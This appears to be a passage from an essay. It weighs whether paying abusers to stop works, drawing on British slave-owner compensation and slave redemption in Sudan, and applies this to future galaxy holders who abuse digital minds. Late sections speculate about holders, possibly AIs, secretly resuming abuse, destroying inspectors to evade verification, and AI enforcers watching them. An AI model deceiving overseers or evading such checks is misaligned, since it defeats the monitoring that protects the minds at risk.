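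The rules for dividing the money helped too. The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, required the commissioners to value people by their average sale price over the eight years ending in 1830, so owners could not raise their payments by bidding up prices once they heard about the plan. The total was also fixed, so extra claims would have shrunk everyone's payment instead of costing the government more. The commissioners had to deduct the value of anyone an owner held illegally. From 1 August 1834 the law no longer recognised slavery in those colonies, so nobody could expect a second payment.

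Slave owners elsewhere may still have learned to hold out for money. French, Danish and Dutch owners later received compensation. Brazilian owners asked for it after abolition in 1888 but got none.

Compensating slave owners made Britain's abolition act easier to pass, because they had influence in Parliament, but Parliament did not need each owner's consent. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states still in the Union if they gradually abolished slavery, and none accepted. A holder with a fortified galaxy would be even freer to refuse than those states were. If the holder did agree, a deal like Britain's would reward the abuser and give the victims nothing, so the other holders would need to set aside resources for the minds they freed.

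### Buying people's freedom in Sudan

During Sudan's civil war, the government in Khartoum armed militias from the Baggara, a group of Arab cattle herders. The militias raided villages of the Dinka people in the south, killed many of the men, and took women and children north as slaves. In 1995 Christian Solidarity International, a Swiss-based charity, began paying Arab middlemen to bring captives back. John Eibner, who led the work, counts 15,447 people freed by October 1999, most recently at about $50 each (*My Career Redeeming Slaves*, 1999).

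Critics feared that the money would encourage more raids. The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger used supply and demand to analyse this worry in a chapter of Appiah and Bunzl's *Buying Freedom*. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) sets out the argument. Redeemers, who buy slaves in order to free them, add to demand and push up the price. At the higher price, people who want slaves for their labour buy fewer, but raiders capture more people. As a result, fewer people remain in slavery, but more are enslaved for a time.

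How much good this does depends on how strongly raiders respond to the price. The economists Cowen and Tabarrok illustrate the point in a textbook with invented quantities:

| | No redeemers | Redeemers, fixed number of captives | Redeemers, raiders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a slave | $15 | $50 | $30 |
| People captured | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| People freed | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| People still enslaved | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |

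With a fixed number of captives, the redeemers spend $40,000 to reduce slavery by 800 people, or $50 per person. If raiders respond by capturing 1,200 more people, the redeemers spend $48,000 to reduce it by 400, or $120 per person. If raiders could supply any number of captives at a constant price, buying freedom would not change the number who stay enslaved. Bunzl reports in *Fusion* that freeing ten people leads to at most ten new enslavements, and probably fewer.

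That result is less reassuring when capture is brutal. Rogers and Swinnerton point out that raiders in Sudan raped captives, killed their relatives and burned their homes, so the harm from 1,200 more captures could easily outweigh the good of having 400 fewer slaves. They also show that redemption can encourage raiding without raising the price of slaves, because redeemers help raiders sell their captives sooner, and that alone makes raiding more profitable. A steady price therefore proves very little, though some observers took it as evidence that redemption was harmless.

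Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) could not establish whether the payments had increased raiding, because nobody had kept systematic records of captures. Raids declined in 1999, but southern rebels had strengthened their defences, and Eibner attributes the decline mainly to those defences. He also said in Christianity Today's *Redeeming Sudan's Slaves* that the raids were political and that his organisation's money was "peanuts". If he was right, the price would have had little effect on raiders, and redemption would have worked fairly well. But Jim Jacobson, a former redeemer, put the price of a slave in northern Sudan at $15, which would have made foreign buyers very attractive customers.

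Some of the people redeemers paid to free were not slaves. Journalists found that rebel soldiers had posed as Arab traders, and rebel officials admitted that some of the children had never been captives. Human Rights Watch opposed foreign buy-backs partly because of this fraud, though it understood why families welcomed any help recovering their children.

Some Dinka and Baggara communities made a different bargain, in which the Baggara stopped raiding, and in some cases helped return captives, in exchange for dry-season access to Dinka pastures and rivers. This rewarded the Baggara for keeping the peace rather than for each captive they returned. The Dinka could see when a raid had happened and close the pastures in response. The government often tried to break up these agreements because it wanted the raids to continue.

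### Checking a deal across space

The Dinka could check their bargain because the Baggara were neighbours. A holder in the Andromeda galaxy could accept regular payments from the Milky Way and secretly resume the abuse. Evidence would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and an order to stop the payments would take as long to travel back, so the holder could collect for about five million years after breaking the deal.

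For larger distances, Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a region of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Delegates from its edge, transmitted as digital copies, would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and their decisions would take another 55 million to get back. The congress could send inspectors back too, but a galaxy breaking the agreement could destroy the inspectors, and the others might never be able to prove it.

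Tomasik suggests settling every galaxy with a mixture of factions, so that each could watch the others locally. One faction might still wipe out the rest before anyone outside knew. He also doubts that complex AIs would keep the same goals for billions of years, so even a deal made before the first probes leave might not last. An AI enforcer like the nightwatchman could check locally whether the holder was keeping a deal, and stop the payments immediately if it wasn't.

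### Which holders could the neighbours safely pay?

Payment is most likely to help if the number of victims is fixed, a final ban follows, and someone can reliably check that the abuse has stopped. Digital minds do not meet the first condition, because a holder who released a million of them could copy a million more the same day. Other holders would do better to buy control of the computers, since each share has limited matter and energy to run them. They could also set a cutoff date before the offer and refuse to pay for any abuse that began after it, much as Britain used old prices.

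The best candidates for payment may be holders who settled their galaxies before there were any nightwatchmen. If nightwatchmen accompanied every later probe, nobody could join that group later, so paying its members would not tempt anyone else. In exchange for more star systems, such a holder would admit a nightwatchman and give it enough power to keep the abuse from restarting. If the holder wanted the payment but refused the nightwatchman, the neighbours should assume that the abuse would continue.
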